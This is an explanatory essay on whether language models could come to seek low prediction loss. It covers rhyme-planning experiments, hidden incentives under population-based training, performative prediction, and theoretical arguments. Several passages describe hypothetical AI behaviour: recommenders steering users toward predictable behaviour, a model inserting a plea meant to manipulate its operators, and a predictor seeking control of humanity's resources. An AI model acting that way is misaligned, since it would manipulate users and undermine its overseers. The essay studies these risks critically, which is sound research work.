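In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 open models, both base and tuned, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They took the average difference between a model's hidden states for first lines with two different rhyme sounds, and added it to the hidden state of one token near the end of a new first line. Most models then rhymed with the other sound about as often as they normally rhymed. Tuned models generally rhymed better than their base versions.

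Maar and colleagues also gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first line or the final word, and had it fill in the missing word. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance. The earlier words in the line had therefore made its ending more predictable. This should also be true of lines by human poets, so the result would point to loss-seeking only if the earlier words made the ending more predictable in the models' lines than in human lines.

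Other studies found much less planning. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to the tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but the features for "habit" affected only the final word. Hanna and Ameisen could change the rhymes of the larger tuned Qwen-3 models by altering features at the end of the first line. But the words the models then wrote before the rhyme suited the new ending no better than the original words had.

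Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models with up to 70 billion parameters, but don't say whether these were base or tuned versions. In the largest model of each of three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the hidden state at the line break. They then replaced the line-break state in each of the 14 models with one from a poem with a different rhyme. This hardly changed the rhyme in 13 of them, because those models were still using the last word of the first line. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break, and the best replacement changed its rhyme in 63% of samples.

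Part of the disagreement comes from where the researchers intervened. Maar and colleagues often altered the hidden state of the word that the next line had to rhyme with. That would change the rhyme even in a model that improvised and attended to that word only at the end of the line. Their deletion test is better evidence of planning, since it depends on the words in between.

Planning can also lead a model away from the easy continuation. Nainani and colleagues also studied programming tasks, including one that required sorting pairs by their second element. The tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote a comma after the name of the list because it was going to specify the second element later in the same command. When the researchers suppressed the features for that later token, the model closed the bracket and ended the function, which made the code shorter and simpler but caused it to fail its test. The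 base version reliably solved the tasks that the tuned version had solved by improvising, but did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues concluded that tuning had refined planning already present in the base model.

### What planning makes possible

A loss-seeking model would have to represent later text and choose earlier words that lead to it. The planning experiments show that some models can do this over short distances, so it would be wrong to dismiss loss-seeking on the grounds that a language model only considers the next token. If some other process set the planned word to the ending that was easiest to predict, Haiku could probably write a line that led there, as it did for the words that the researchers supplied. But none of these experiments identified a process that picks endings because they are easy to predict.

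Prediction training may not put much pressure on models to plan well. Hanna and Ameisen note that if a model fails to predict "an", teacher forcing supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant". They suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. This is another reason not to take a tuned model's planning as evidence about base models.

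Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training could make models safer or easier to interpret, since all the computation at each position would go toward predicting the next token. This training would discourage pre-caching, but the gradients it removes never rewarded the model for text that is easy to predict, so it wouldn't remove such a reward.

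## What changes when predictions affect the data a system learns from?

When a system's predictions affect the data it later learns from, it can lower its loss by making that data easier to predict. An incentive to do so can therefore exist, unlike with fixed text. Many learning algorithms still never respond to it, because an ordinary gradient step fits a prediction to the data that arrived and ignores how earlier predictions changed that data. The incentive matters much more when a training process compares whole systems by the loss they reach after their predictions have affected the data.

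### Hidden and revealed incentives

A news site's recommender has to predict which articles readers will click. Its predictions could improve if it learned more about its readers, or if it drove away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict. Driving readers away would be an *auto-induced distributional shift*, which is a change in a learner's inputs caused by the learner's own outputs. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied these shifts in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Such a shift isn't always bad. For example, a good collision warning changes the data by preventing the crash it predicts.

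Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behavior *revealed* if a learner with enough capacity and training would pick up that behavior more often than chance, and *hidden* if it wouldn't. A learner can also fail to act on a revealed incentive because it is too small or hasn't trained long enough. An experimenter who sees no steering therefore can't easily tell whether the incentive was hidden or the task was too hard. Krueger and colleagues avoided this problem by building tasks so simple that a learner should act on any revealed incentive.

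### Paying now for an easier prediction later

In the first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that each have an average of 0, so the best prediction for each is 0. But whenever the learner predicts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number is exactly 0 at the next step.

The test measures squared error. Write m for the learner's prediction of the second number, which has a variance of 1, and suppose the first number also has a variance of 1 when it is random. A learner that keeps predicting 0 for the first number and m for the second has an expected error per step of

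1 + 1 + m² if m is at most 0.5

0 + 1 + m² if m is above 0.5

Honest predictions give an error of 2, and predicting just above 0.5 gives about 1.25, because it raises the current error by a little over 0.25 but lowers the error at the next step by 1.

Gradient descent doesn't find this trade-off. The expected slope of the current error with respect to m is 2m, whether or not the first number is random, so on average each step pulls m back toward zero. The variance of the first number affects the current error, but it depends on the previous prediction, which the current step treats as fixed. The ∇p(x) term, which was zero for fixed text, isn't zero here, but the program never computes it. Krueger and colleagues found that systems trained with plain gradient descent almost never acted on the incentive.

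They then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners side by side. After a fixed number of steps, the program ranks the learners by their latest error. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, including their weights, and randomly changes training settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and frequent selection, the learners often ended up predicting above 0.5, even though the error measure was the same and the learners still learned only by gradient descent between rankings.

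Selection can do this because it uses only the final score, which already includes the effects of earlier predictions. High learning rates make m fluctuate with the random numbers, so a few learners go above 0.5 by chance. At the next step they have a lower error than their neighbors, and the program copies them. Gradient descent then pulls the copies back toward zero, but the next round of selection favors those that are still above 0.5. A larger population contains more such learners, and frequent selection gives the program more chances to copy them.

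### Cooperating with a past self

The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did in the last round and what it does now:

| Last round | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises an agent's reward by 1/2 in the present round and lowers it by 1 in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues set the agents to learn only from the present round's reward, so the agents should not have responded to the incentive to cooperate. With ordinary learning they didn't, but under population-based training they often cooperated.

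This happened even when the program selected after every round, which is surprising because one round seems too short for cooperation to benefit an agent. It happens because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to be in the better row of the table. Suppose five agents are all cooperating and one switches permanently to defecting. The defector scores 1/2 in the first round and −1/2 from then on, while the cooperators keep scoring 0. The program copies the defector at first, but soon starts replacing defectors with cooperators.

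To separate this correlation from the effect of a longer time horizon, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer learning process that added up reward over several rounds. The agents again learned to cooperate, but only when the total covered more than one round.

Krueger and colleagues also found a case with no outer process. *Q-learning* keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of the five runs they first show, a Q-learning agent kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time, even though it too counted only the present round. Whenever the estimate for defecting was higher, the agent switched to defecting, and its rewards soon fell to −1/2, which lowered that estimate again.

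The three-out-of-five result is weaker than it looks. Over all 30 runs, 10 agents mostly cooperated, and only from a special starting point, with one invented memory of a bad result from defecting and a first round that counted as following cooperation. Without this set-up, the agents always learned to defect. The result still shows that removing the outer loop doesn't always hide an incentive. An important difference is that Q-learning learns the value of its own actions from whatever reward came with them, while next-token training compares a prediction with the correct token and keeps no such estimates.

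### Changing the audience

Krueger and colleagues' largest experiment simulates the news site, with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step a reader arrives, a small network predicts which article the reader will choose, and the site draws the top article from those predictions. The more readers like the top article, the more loyal they become to the site, and their interest in its topic always grows. The network is trained only to predict clicks.

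The simulation builds in some shift whatever the recommender does, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection adds to it. They compared 20 trials that used population-based training to select for accuracy with 20 that did not. Selection produced accurate recommenders sooner. It also made the audience and its interests change faster, and the interests changed more overall. The audience typically narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

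Part of this could be a side effect of better prediction, so they also compared recommenders at equal accuracy. Selection was associated with less change in the audience below about 60% accuracy and more change above it. This fits the idea that recommenders must already predict fairly well before selection can favor those that gain by changing their readers.

*Context swapping* was meant to remove the incentive. With ten learners, for example, the program runs ten copies of the environment and moves every learner to a different copy at each step. A learner that gives something up to make the next number easy to predict has moved to another copy by the time that number arrives, so a competitor gets the lower error. In both of the simple tests, swapping reduced the unwanted behavior to nearly the level of ordinary learning. The exception was a population of ten with selection after every round,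 where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping failed on the news site. It made recommenders learn less well when there was no selection, and it hardly affected the shift when there was selection. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment, because the ten audiences become different from each other and the best predictions for one stop working for another.

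### Predictions that come true because somebody made them

The Predict-O-Matic, a well-known thought experiment in AI safety, is a machine that learns to predict anything by moving its outputs toward what happened. People act on its predictions, so some come true only because the machine made them. There may be several such self-fulfilling predictions, and the machine would be loss-seeking if it chose the one that made the world easiest to predict. But moving outputs toward past observations doesn't select among futures, and the machine's predictions might cycle without ever reaching one that comes true.

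A prediction that comes true once people have reacted to it is called a *fixed point*. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to economists who asked whether a published forecast of the economy could be correct, given that people react to forecasts. In 1954 Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that a correct forecast must exist if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. If both are numbers between 0 and 1, the graph of the outcome against the forecast is an unbroken curve from the left edge of the unit square to the right edge, so it must meet the diagonal where the outcome equals the forecast.

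Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning, in an earlier paper also called *Performative Prediction*. Write R(w, v) for the loss of a model with weights w on the data that arise when a model with weights v is in use. A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would do better on the data it gives rise to:

R(w, w) ≤ R(w′, w) for every w′

It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would give rise to:

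R(w, w) ≤ R(w′, w′) for every w′

A stable model has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own predictions help produce. Another model might still reach a lower loss, because its predictions could produce data that is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since nothing in the stable model's data counts against it.

They also split the loss of a new model w, which replaces a model v, into two parts:

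R(w, w) = R(w, v) + [R(w, w) − R(w, v)]

The model can lower R(w, v) by *learning* to predict the existing data better. Loss-seeking is a form of *steering*, in which the model can lower the part in brackets by changing the data to something it predicts better.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give an example that makes the difference concrete. A newspaper forecasts the chance of a bank run, and readers withdraw their money if the forecast is alarming enough. When the forecast is p, the actual chance of a run is

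f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the newspaper sets each new forecast to the frequency of runs that followed the previous forecast. If it starts at 50%, the next forecast is 47.6%, and later ones fall toward 10%. If it starts at 70%, the next is 71.8%, and later ones rise toward 90%. The forecast never settles at 60% unless it starts there, because any small departure grows.

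The newspaper's starting forecast determines whether it settles at 10% or 90%. These two forecasts happen to have the same log loss, about 0.47 bits. But if the bank's depositors behaved differently, the same process could settle at 30% or 95%. A newspaper that started low would then end at 30%, with a loss of 0.88 bits, even though its loss would have been only 0.29 bits at 95%.

By contrast, a newspaper that chose its forecast to get the lowest loss after publication would, with the original formula, announce about a 97% chance of a run. The actual chance would then be about 94%, and the loss would be about 0.36 bits. The newspaper would make a bank run likely in order to lower its loss, and it would slightly overstate the chance of one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions, forecasts chosen this way are almost never exactly honest. They recommend procedures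 that hold the outcome probabilities fixed while improving the forecast, because these lead to honest forecasts and don't select a fixed point for any purpose.

### What repeated retraining guarantees

Retraining doesn't always converge. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example where the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A model retrained to fit the latest outcome alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever and is wrong every time.

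Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. One condition is that the loss curves upward in every direction as the weights change. The loss of a large neural network doesn't have this shape, so the theorem doesn't directly cover language models.

Farina and Perdomo prove that running a *no-regret* algorithm and then picking at random among the models it passed through gives a stable mixture, however the data respond to the predictions. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, scored on the same data. In the alternating example, one stable mixture predicts just above 1/2 half the time and just below it the other half. The outcomes are then evenly split between 0 and 1, and no single prediction does better on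 them.

This doesn't give the algorithm any preference for easy data. Regret compares models only on the data that actually arrived, not on the data each of the other models would have produced. An algorithm can therefore have no regret and still end up with data much harder to predict than they needed to be.

Optimizing R(w, w) directly produces a preference for easy data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe methods that deploy slightly different models, measure the loss on the data that follow, and move toward the models with lower loss. Other methods explore more widely and use the results of each release to learn about the others. How much a developer can achieve this way depends on what is known about the data's response to a model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) classifies the field by how much of this is known. Population-based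 training has a similar effect without anyone intending it, and reinforcement learning has it by design when it rewards predictable output.

### Text that earlier models wrote

Some of the web text available for training language models is now written by AI. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that in August 2026 about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated text. The share had been rising by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. *RAG Collapse* (2026) examined the pages that ChatGPT cited in its answers. A classifier labeled 38.9% of them AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June.

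The share of AI-generated text varies a lot between sites. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) collects estimates of about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, over 5% for new English Wikipedia articles, and around 2.5% for Reddit posts between 2022 and mid-2024. These figures depend on imperfect detectors, and they describe what is on the web, not what developers keep after filtering. Even so, a training set collected today very likely contains some text written by earlier models.

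One model's output can therefore affect a later model's training loss. But this would reward steering only if the later loss affected the weights that produced the output, and ordinarily it doesn't. The earlier model has finished training by the time its text reaches the web, and the later model learns to predict that text as a fixed document. Training may reward the later model for recognizing how language models write, perhaps by drawing on its own similar workings, but this makes its predictions more accurate without changing the documents.

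Even if a developer continues training the same network on a new crawl, the gradient only rewards predicting those documents better. Training would also reward influence that makes later text easier to predict if the developer ran several families of models, let each one influence its own part of the web, and kept the family with the lowest loss on the new text from its part. This would be a very slow form of population-based training.

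Text can still get more predictable from one generation to the next even if nothing rewards predictability. In the earlier two-token example, 60% of documents started with A, and A led to a second token that was harder to predict. Suppose a laboratory samples a thousand documents from its model, trains a new model only on those, and keeps repeating this. Assume each new model matches the sampled frequency of A exactly and still gets the second token's probabilities right. The first sample might contain 590 or 615 documents that start with A, and the next model would take that as its new frequency. These random changes accumulate until every document starts with A or every document starts with B.

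Once only A or only B remains, the first token is perfectly predictable. But each round leaves the frequency of A unchanged on average, so the process has exactly a 60% chance of ending with only A. The loss would then be 3 bits per document, up from an average of 2.77 bits at the start. A process that minimized loss would end with only B, whose documents have zero loss. If the laboratory always took the more probable first token instead of sampling, it would get only A after a single round.

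Mixing in human documents pulls the frequency back toward 60%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that retraining generative models partly on their own output converges if the generated share is small enough.

### Models that learn in use, and models chosen by test loss

When a model keeps learning while people use it, its outputs affect its loss much more directly. Suppose a chatbot updates its weights after every message to better predict its users' replies. Replies to yes-or-no questions are easy to predict, so asking more of them would lower its loss, which creates an incentive to ask them. This is close to the condition Byrnes described in 2019.

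Ordinary updates would still leave out the incentive to ask questions with predictable answers. After a user answers "yes", the update makes the model better at predicting "yes" after that question, but it doesn't reinforce the choice of question for leading to low loss. If the program also trains on the question as ordinary text, that training has zero effect on average, as it does for any fresh sample from the model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish releasing an updated model after every example from collecting many examples first. Faster releases let the updated model influence new data sooner, but they don't add the missing gradient term, which would account for how the choice of question affects the loss.

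The incentive would show up if the developer discarded the conversations that the model predicted badly and trained on the rest, including the model's own messages. Conversations with yes-or-no questions would survive this filter more often, so training would make such questions more common. The filter would reinforce asking easy questions, even though it might look like a harmless way to remove garbled text. Anyone checking a continually trained model for this problem would therefore need to examine how its developer filters data and selects models, as well as the loss.

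Choosing models by their loss on a fixed set of test documents still doesn't reward steering, though it can favor models that happen to suit those documents. Krueger and colleagues mention a related incentive to overfit a test set. Developers normally hide this incentive from a learner by withholding the test data. Overfitting would make the loss a misleading measure of accuracy.

The answer changes if the test documents come from sources the model has already influenced. A laboratory might release several models to separate groups of users and choose the one that best predicts its own users' latest messages. A model whose users had come to write more predictably would have an advantage, so the laboratory would be selecting for models that steer users toward predictable writing while believing it was selecting for accuracy.

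### Does closing the loop make predictors act on the world?

According to one argument, predictors tend to become agents of a kind as their outputs return to them as inputs. The argument draws on *active inference*, a theory of the brain in which an organism reduces prediction error both by correcting its model of the world and by acting to make the world match its predictions. A language model already affects the world through the text it writes, but it mostly learns about those effects late or not at all, because training is infrequent and uses old data. Continual learning, live web access and newer training sets all return more of those effects to the model, and sooner. Training could then favor computations that lower loss by making the world match the model's predictions.

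The argument doesn't require the model to want anything. Suppose a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Users learn the explanation and repeat it in blogs and papers. The next model trains on those pages, and if it contains the computation that produced the explanation, training strengthens that computation.

Predictions do change the text that later models learn from. But in the example, training strengthens a computation because its output became common, not because that output was easy to predict. If people had preferred a rambling, unpredictable explanation, training would have strengthened whatever produced it. Which outputs spread depends on what people choose to copy. This could make a model's habits self-perpetuating, much like the fixed points that the bank forecasts settle into, and could greatly affect what people read and believe, but it isn't yet a preference for low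 loss.

Another weakness in the argument is that a closed loop doesn't guarantee that the predictor will exploit it. Closing the loop creates an incentive, but whether the predictor learns to act on it depends on how the training process assigns credit. In Krueger and colleagues' prediction test, the loop was completely closed and predictions had an effect at the next step, yet plain gradient descent did not train the predictor to exploit this. Live web access changes even less, because a model can read about the effects of its earlier answers without any update to its weights, so nothing rewards it for having caused them.

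The same experiments give the argument some support, because adding one layer of selection produced steering without any change to the loss. Developers often choose among models, data filters and training recipes, and the argument becomes stronger the more those choices depend on data that the models have influenced. There is no comparable experiment on large language models, though a later proposal would adapt Krueger and colleagues' test to them.

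In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) avoid the problem by definition. They count a model as purely predictive only if it makes each output the best prediction possible and never chooses early outputs to make later ones easier to predict. Such a model would not turn the world into a supercomputer to help it predict, unless it was predicting someone who would. They treat whether training produces such a model as a separate question, and list an agent that maximizes its long-run predictive accuracy among the other things a trained language model might be.

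## Could a model come to seek low loss though training never rewarded it?

A model could come to seek low loss without any reward for it, because training only tests a network on the documents in its training data. Two networks can make the same predictions on all of those documents, and so have the same training loss, but behave differently when they run on their own output. One might keep predicting how the document would continue, while the other steers toward text that is easy to predict. Which one training produces depends on which kind of network gradient descent tends to find, and researchers know much less about that than about what training rewards.

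There are five main proposals for how loss-seeking could arise. Three could affect the text that today's models produce: a model might recognize its own output, lean toward the easier of two equally likely continuations, or portray an AI that wants low loss. In the other two, a model adopts low loss as its own goal or is mistaken about what its answers cause. Both require a model to represent how its outputs affect its later inputs and to act on this, so they mostly concern much stronger models.

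### Low loss as the model's own goal

The argument that a model could come to seek low loss starts from the simplicity of that goal. Hubinger and colleagues ask how much a network that already understands the world well would have to add to have a given goal. It would have to add a lot to aim at satisfying human preferences, which are complicated, but almost nothing to aim at minimizing prediction loss, since nearly all the difficulty of predicting text lies in understanding the world that produces it. They find this reassuring because, if the prediction goal is about as simple as any other, gradient descent is less likely to produce a network that has some other goal and predicts well only as a means to it. But the same simplicity would make low loss an easy goal for a network to acquire.

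What such a network would do depends on what exactly it aims for. Hubinger and colleagues compare several possibilities, three of which matter here:

| Kind of network | How it chooses an output | On its own text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimizing its loss | Estimates which token the training set would contain at this point | Predicts honestly, as if it were still in training |
| Agent maximizing long-run accuracy | Picks the outputs with the best total accuracy over a long period | May predict badly now to make later predictions easier |
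| Predictive model | Gives the most likely next observation from a fixed source, such as certain websites in certain years | Predicts honestly |

In the earlier two-token example, where A came first 60% of the time and led to the harder second token, all three would give A 60% on the training documents. When they generate their own text, only the agent that maximizes long-run accuracy would have a reason to write B nearly every time. So a network with low loss as its goal is loss-seeking only if that goal also covers later tokens, including those its own outputs help determine.

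Hubinger and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a goal would extend this far. Next-token training doesn't directly reward a network for pursuing anything over the long term, so gradient descent would have to take an extra step to produce a long-term goal. But a good predictor of human text has to predict people who make long-term plans, so it probably contains machinery for planning. Gradient descent might repurpose that machinery, which they consider especially likely once reinforcement learning begins.

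They don't give a numerical probability that a model would be purely predictive. They set aside several simpler possibilities, such as a loose collection of rules of thumb, because they doubt that these could reach human-level performance. Among the remaining possibilities, they find a predictive model plausible, and they say it is the easiest to train of the safe and capable systems they know of. Confirming that a model is purely predictive, they say, would probably require tools for inspecting the network's internals.

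Simplicity can't favor a network that steers during training. In the two-token example, steering toward B added 1.08 bits of loss per document on fixed text. Even if a steering network were simpler by 1,000 bits, one that didn't steer would give the better overall account of the data after 926 documents. In 2019, David Krueger argued that a network might learn to achieve people's aims optimally because this is a simpler idea than achieving them as a person would. Cohen and Hutter (2025) reply similarly in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that a predictor has to account for all of its data, and that people rarely act optimally. But this reply doesn't rule out a network that steers only on its own output, because that steering doesn't raise its training loss.

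### Does training install its own target?

An influential objection, first made about reinforcement learning, is that people who expect a system to want its reward misunderstand what reward does. Suppose a programmer rewards a robot for putting trash in a can. Each reward strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. It doesn't create a thought about reward, and it strengthens one only if the robot already had that thought and it helped produce the action.

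When a language model learns to predict a closing bracket, the gradient strengthens whatever kept track of the opening bracket. A computation that represented the loss and aimed to lower it would have to exist already, and improve some prediction, before the gradient could strengthen it.

Training selects for low loss, but it does not necessarily select for networks that aim at low loss. It selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with low loss on the training documents, including knowledge of grammar and geography. Evolution is the usual comparison. It selected human ancestors for leaving descendants, and it produced people who care about food and friends and who use contraception.

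People draw opposite conclusions about danger from the comparison with evolution. Some take it as a warning that training will leave powerful systems with goals that nobody chose and nobody can infer from the training target. Others, including the person who raised the objection about reward, conclude that fears of reward-maximizing systems lack support, and that developers should study which computations their training strengthens. On either view, the comparison is a reason to doubt that a base model would end up wanting low loss, even if it may also be a good argument for worrying about AI. *What goals will AIs have?*, a list of hypotheses about a future AI system, likewise covers developers' intentions, reward and proxies for reward before it discusses next-token training under "other goals".

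The objection has a gap for language models. Its author later acknowledged that these models already have a concept of reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing computations that use it. Base models start from random weights, with no concept of loss. By the time one has trained on enough text about machine learning to represent its own loss, it already predicts well by other methods, so aiming at low loss would have to improve on those methods.

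A model might come to seek low loss because doing so helps it manage its own computation. A predictor has limited capacity and must somehow settle what to work out and what to store for later. A network that compared the likely results of its options could do better than one with fixed habits, and gradient descent would then favor it. The more familiar ways for a language model to become goal-directed, such as imitating a person with goals, being tuned by reinforcement learning, or supplying forecasts to a program that picks actions, don't involve a goal of low loss. Supporters of the argument about managing computation had no worrying example when they made it, and expected one only in much larger models.

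Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, extended this idea in 2008. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct his argument, good prediction requires deciding where to direct attention, and those decisions serve the goal of accurate prediction. Most goals are easier to achieve with control over humanity and its resources, so the part of the system that directs attention would notice this and try to take control.

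Cohen and Hutter reply that this part only needs to model a short computation that ends when the system makes its prediction. During training, it has never observed its choices affecting anything else. To represent their effects on the outside world, it would also need an account of how each possible choice changes one particular computer on Earth, and that account would explain its past experience no better. Knowing a lot about Earth wouldn't provide that account, because the real Earth contains only the choice the system actually makes, not the alternatives it has to compare.

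This reply works for a single prediction, but in free-running generation each output becomes part of the next input. The pre-caching experiments also showed that a transformer's computation at earlier tokens serves later ones, so a part that directs attention wouldn't serve only the current prediction. The model is protected because, during training, its hidden states affected its later predictions but its outputs never affected its later inputs. A network that relied on this experience would ignore the influence its outputs have in use, though one that could infer its real situation from text might not.

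Hubinger and colleagues have a related worry that a model that manages its own computation well might come to treat the rest of the world as one more computing resource. They think such a model would be very hard to identify from its behavior without deceiving it about its situation.

A goal that makes no difference during training also tends not to survive it. Cohen and Hutter imagine a network with one part that works out what a person would write and another part, with its own long-term goal, that only approves the result until training ends. A constant "yes" would work just as well as the second part, so gradient updates should gradually repurpose its weights for something more useful. They admit that this argument isn't conclusive and that shared weights complicate it. Transformers do share weights between positions. The argument is also weaker if the goal is useful during training because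 it directs attention.

They make a similar point about planning machinery. A network that imitates planners may be able to compute a plan, but the plan is just another internal result. Something must also connect it to the network's outputs, and the need to imitate people doesn't supply that connection.

### A mistake about cause and effect

The 2019 worry about manipulative predictions came with a mechanism that doesn't require a goal. For example, suppose a system has to complete the sentence "A promising solar cell material is", and its users then give it journal articles about whichever material it names. Its two candidates are pyrite and hematite. Articles about pyrite tend to be confusing, while articles about hematite are clear.

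Suppose the system considers each possible answer together with the text that will follow it, and favors the combination that seems most plausible overall. The confusing articles would then count against pyrite. The system would be choosing its answer partly for the text it leads to, and would name hematite more often than the evidence about solar cells supports.

A few numbers show why this is a mistake. Let the evidence give pyrite a probability of 60% and hematite 40%, and suppose that a typical pyrite article has a loss of 5,000 bits and a typical hematite article 3,000. The probability of the answer "pyrite" followed by one particular article is about 0.6 × 2^−5000, against 0.4 × 2^−3000 for hematite. Compared one at a time, the pyrite stories look hopeless. But there are about 2^2000 times as many of them, and a consistent predictor adds them all up:

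P(pyrite) = Σ P(pyrite, article) = 0.6

where the sum covers every possible article. How hard the articles are to predict drops out. A system that compares only a handful of specific stories misses this. So does *beam search*, a way of generating text that keeps only the few most probable partial texts at each step. Drawing one token at a time from the model's probabilities avoids the problem.

The author later revised the original argument, accepting that this reasoning is illogical, but still thought a capable system might do it because practical shortcuts have biases and people make similar mistakes. A second version of the argument involves cause and effect. Suppose a system gives X a probability of 50% and Y a probability of 1%, then learns that X always causes Y. It must raise Y to at least 50% or lower X to 1% or less. If its evidence about X was sound, it should raise Y. But a system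 that doesn't know why it gave those probabilities might lower X instead. If X is the system's own answer, it has then changed that answer because of an effect the answer would have.

In the strangest example, the text begins "Today, the EU passed a law". The system evaluates continuing with a plea from someone trapped in a GPU (a computer chip), who will suffer unless the operators make every later input a zero. Suppose the plea is 25 tokens long with a loss of 15 bits per token, ordinary text has a loss of 3 bits per token, and a long run of zeros has almost none. If the operators reliably complied, the plea would give a lower total loss than ordinary text once the text ran past 125 tokens. The author expected this mainly in the middle of a very confusing file, where no ordinary continuation seemed likely.

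One reader replied that gradient descent would prevent this. If the real document goes on to describe a law about corn, the update makes "corn" more likely and the plea less likely, no matter how easy the zeros would have been to predict. Learning to think in terms of long contexts doesn't help the system escape this effect, because training also weakens any high-level idea that leads to bad next-token predictions.

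The author answered that training doesn't need to reward the whole strategy, because each part is useful for ordinary prediction. The model looks for patterns everywhere (including in its own operation), considers what kind of text this might be, and prefers an unsurprising interpretation. The manipulation would be a side effect of combining these habits.

The reply about gradients is still stronger in most cases, because fixed documents also contain choices that lead to easier or harder text. A network that gave "pyrite" too low a probability because difficult text would follow would make the same kind of error on thousands of ordinary documents, and training would correct it each time. The error could survive only if the network treated real interaction differently from everything it saw in training. To do that, the network would have to recognize that its answer will determine its next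 input, so the problem is more likely in systems that reason at length about their own situation.

Another reader pointed out that a system trained only to predict the next token learns nothing new by consulting its own predictions of later text. A system that fills in blanks in the middle of a text might learn something this way, since it could check a guess in both directions. A system that reasons for a long time before answering may well detect that its probabilities are inconsistent without being able to fix them.

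Even where the causal mistake occurs, it doesn't always lead the system to seek low loss. It steers the system away from consequences to which the system had assigned low probability, and these can be very easy to predict once they begin. For example, if a certain answer would be followed by a thousand blank lines, which the system rates as improbable, the mistake would make that answer less likely, even though the blank lines would have almost no loss after the first few. The argument's author was also unsure what goal, if any, such a system would be working toward.

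### Recognizing its own output

*Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs* predicts that as a model generates a long text, its errors will accumulate and the text will become less like its training data. The essay suggests that more capable models will probably be able to detect that a language model wrote the text. They may then behave oddly, perhaps by imitating earlier models whose writing was in their training data. The essay says it's unclear what a model should do in this situation.

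A model's probabilities are always right for text sampled from them, so in the two-token example it makes no error on its own text whether it gives A 60% or 10%. If a model understood that it was predicting itself, it could no longer use accuracy to choose between these probabilities, and even a slight preference for easy text could determine its choice.

But when the network recognizes its own writing, accuracy doesn't push it toward predictable text, because very random text would be an equally accurate prediction. The network can also keep using the computations it used to continue human documents, so it doesn't have to solve a new problem. Self-recognition could let a drive toward low loss affect what the network writes, but the drive would have to come from somewhere else.

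The more likely effect is imitation. The web now contains a lot of text by earlier models, so a base model can learn how they write. When a passage resembles their output, a faithful prediction continues it in their style. If earlier models wrote more predictably than people do, the new model's text would become more predictable too, which could easily be mistaken for loss-seeking. This could happen in today's base models.

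A model can also write differently because it fails to recognize its own output. If it randomly generates the sentence "The museum is open on Mondays", it may treat this as information from a writer who had checked. Later sentences will then agree with the first, making the text more consistent, but only because the model drew a faulty inference from a random choice.

Hubinger and colleagues expect next-token training to give a network only a weak incentive to understand its own situation. This knowledge helps the network predict a few kinds of things, such as how developers select data, what other AI systems write, and its own output if some of it ends up in the training set. They think self-fulfilling predictions are a greater risk when developers tune a model on its own outputs.

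A more speculative argument starts from a training set that contains documents written by copies of the model being trained. The model might reason that its copies shared its tendencies. In the two-token example, the loss would be 2 bits per document lower if the model and the copy that wrote the documents both gave A a probability of 10% instead of 60%. A model that cared about loss and treated the copy's behavior as tied to its own would therefore lean toward B.

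Training would not teach the model to reason like this, because the copy finished the documents before the model read them. The gradient rewards matching what the copy wrote, whether or not the copy leaned toward B. The argument also works only if the model already cares about loss, so it might explain how a drive spreads to new situations, but not where the drive came from.

### When two continuations are about equally likely

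In a comment on *Simulator framing and confusions about LLMs*, porby considered two equally probable continuations, one of which would make a later token easier to predict. Favoring that one would raise the model's loss very little. porby wrote that a well-calibrated predictor can make its own predictions easier while keeping its loss low, but only where the context leaves room for it, and often there isn't much.

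If the true probabilities are 50% each and the model instead gives the easier continuation 50% plus a small amount ε, its expected loss rises by about 2.9 × ε² bits. The increase is 0.0003 bits at 51%, 0.007 at 55%, and 0.03 at 60%. Because the increase depends on the square of ε, small biases barely raise the loss. The same is true of small departures from any moderately uncertain prediction, so an exact tie isn't necessary.

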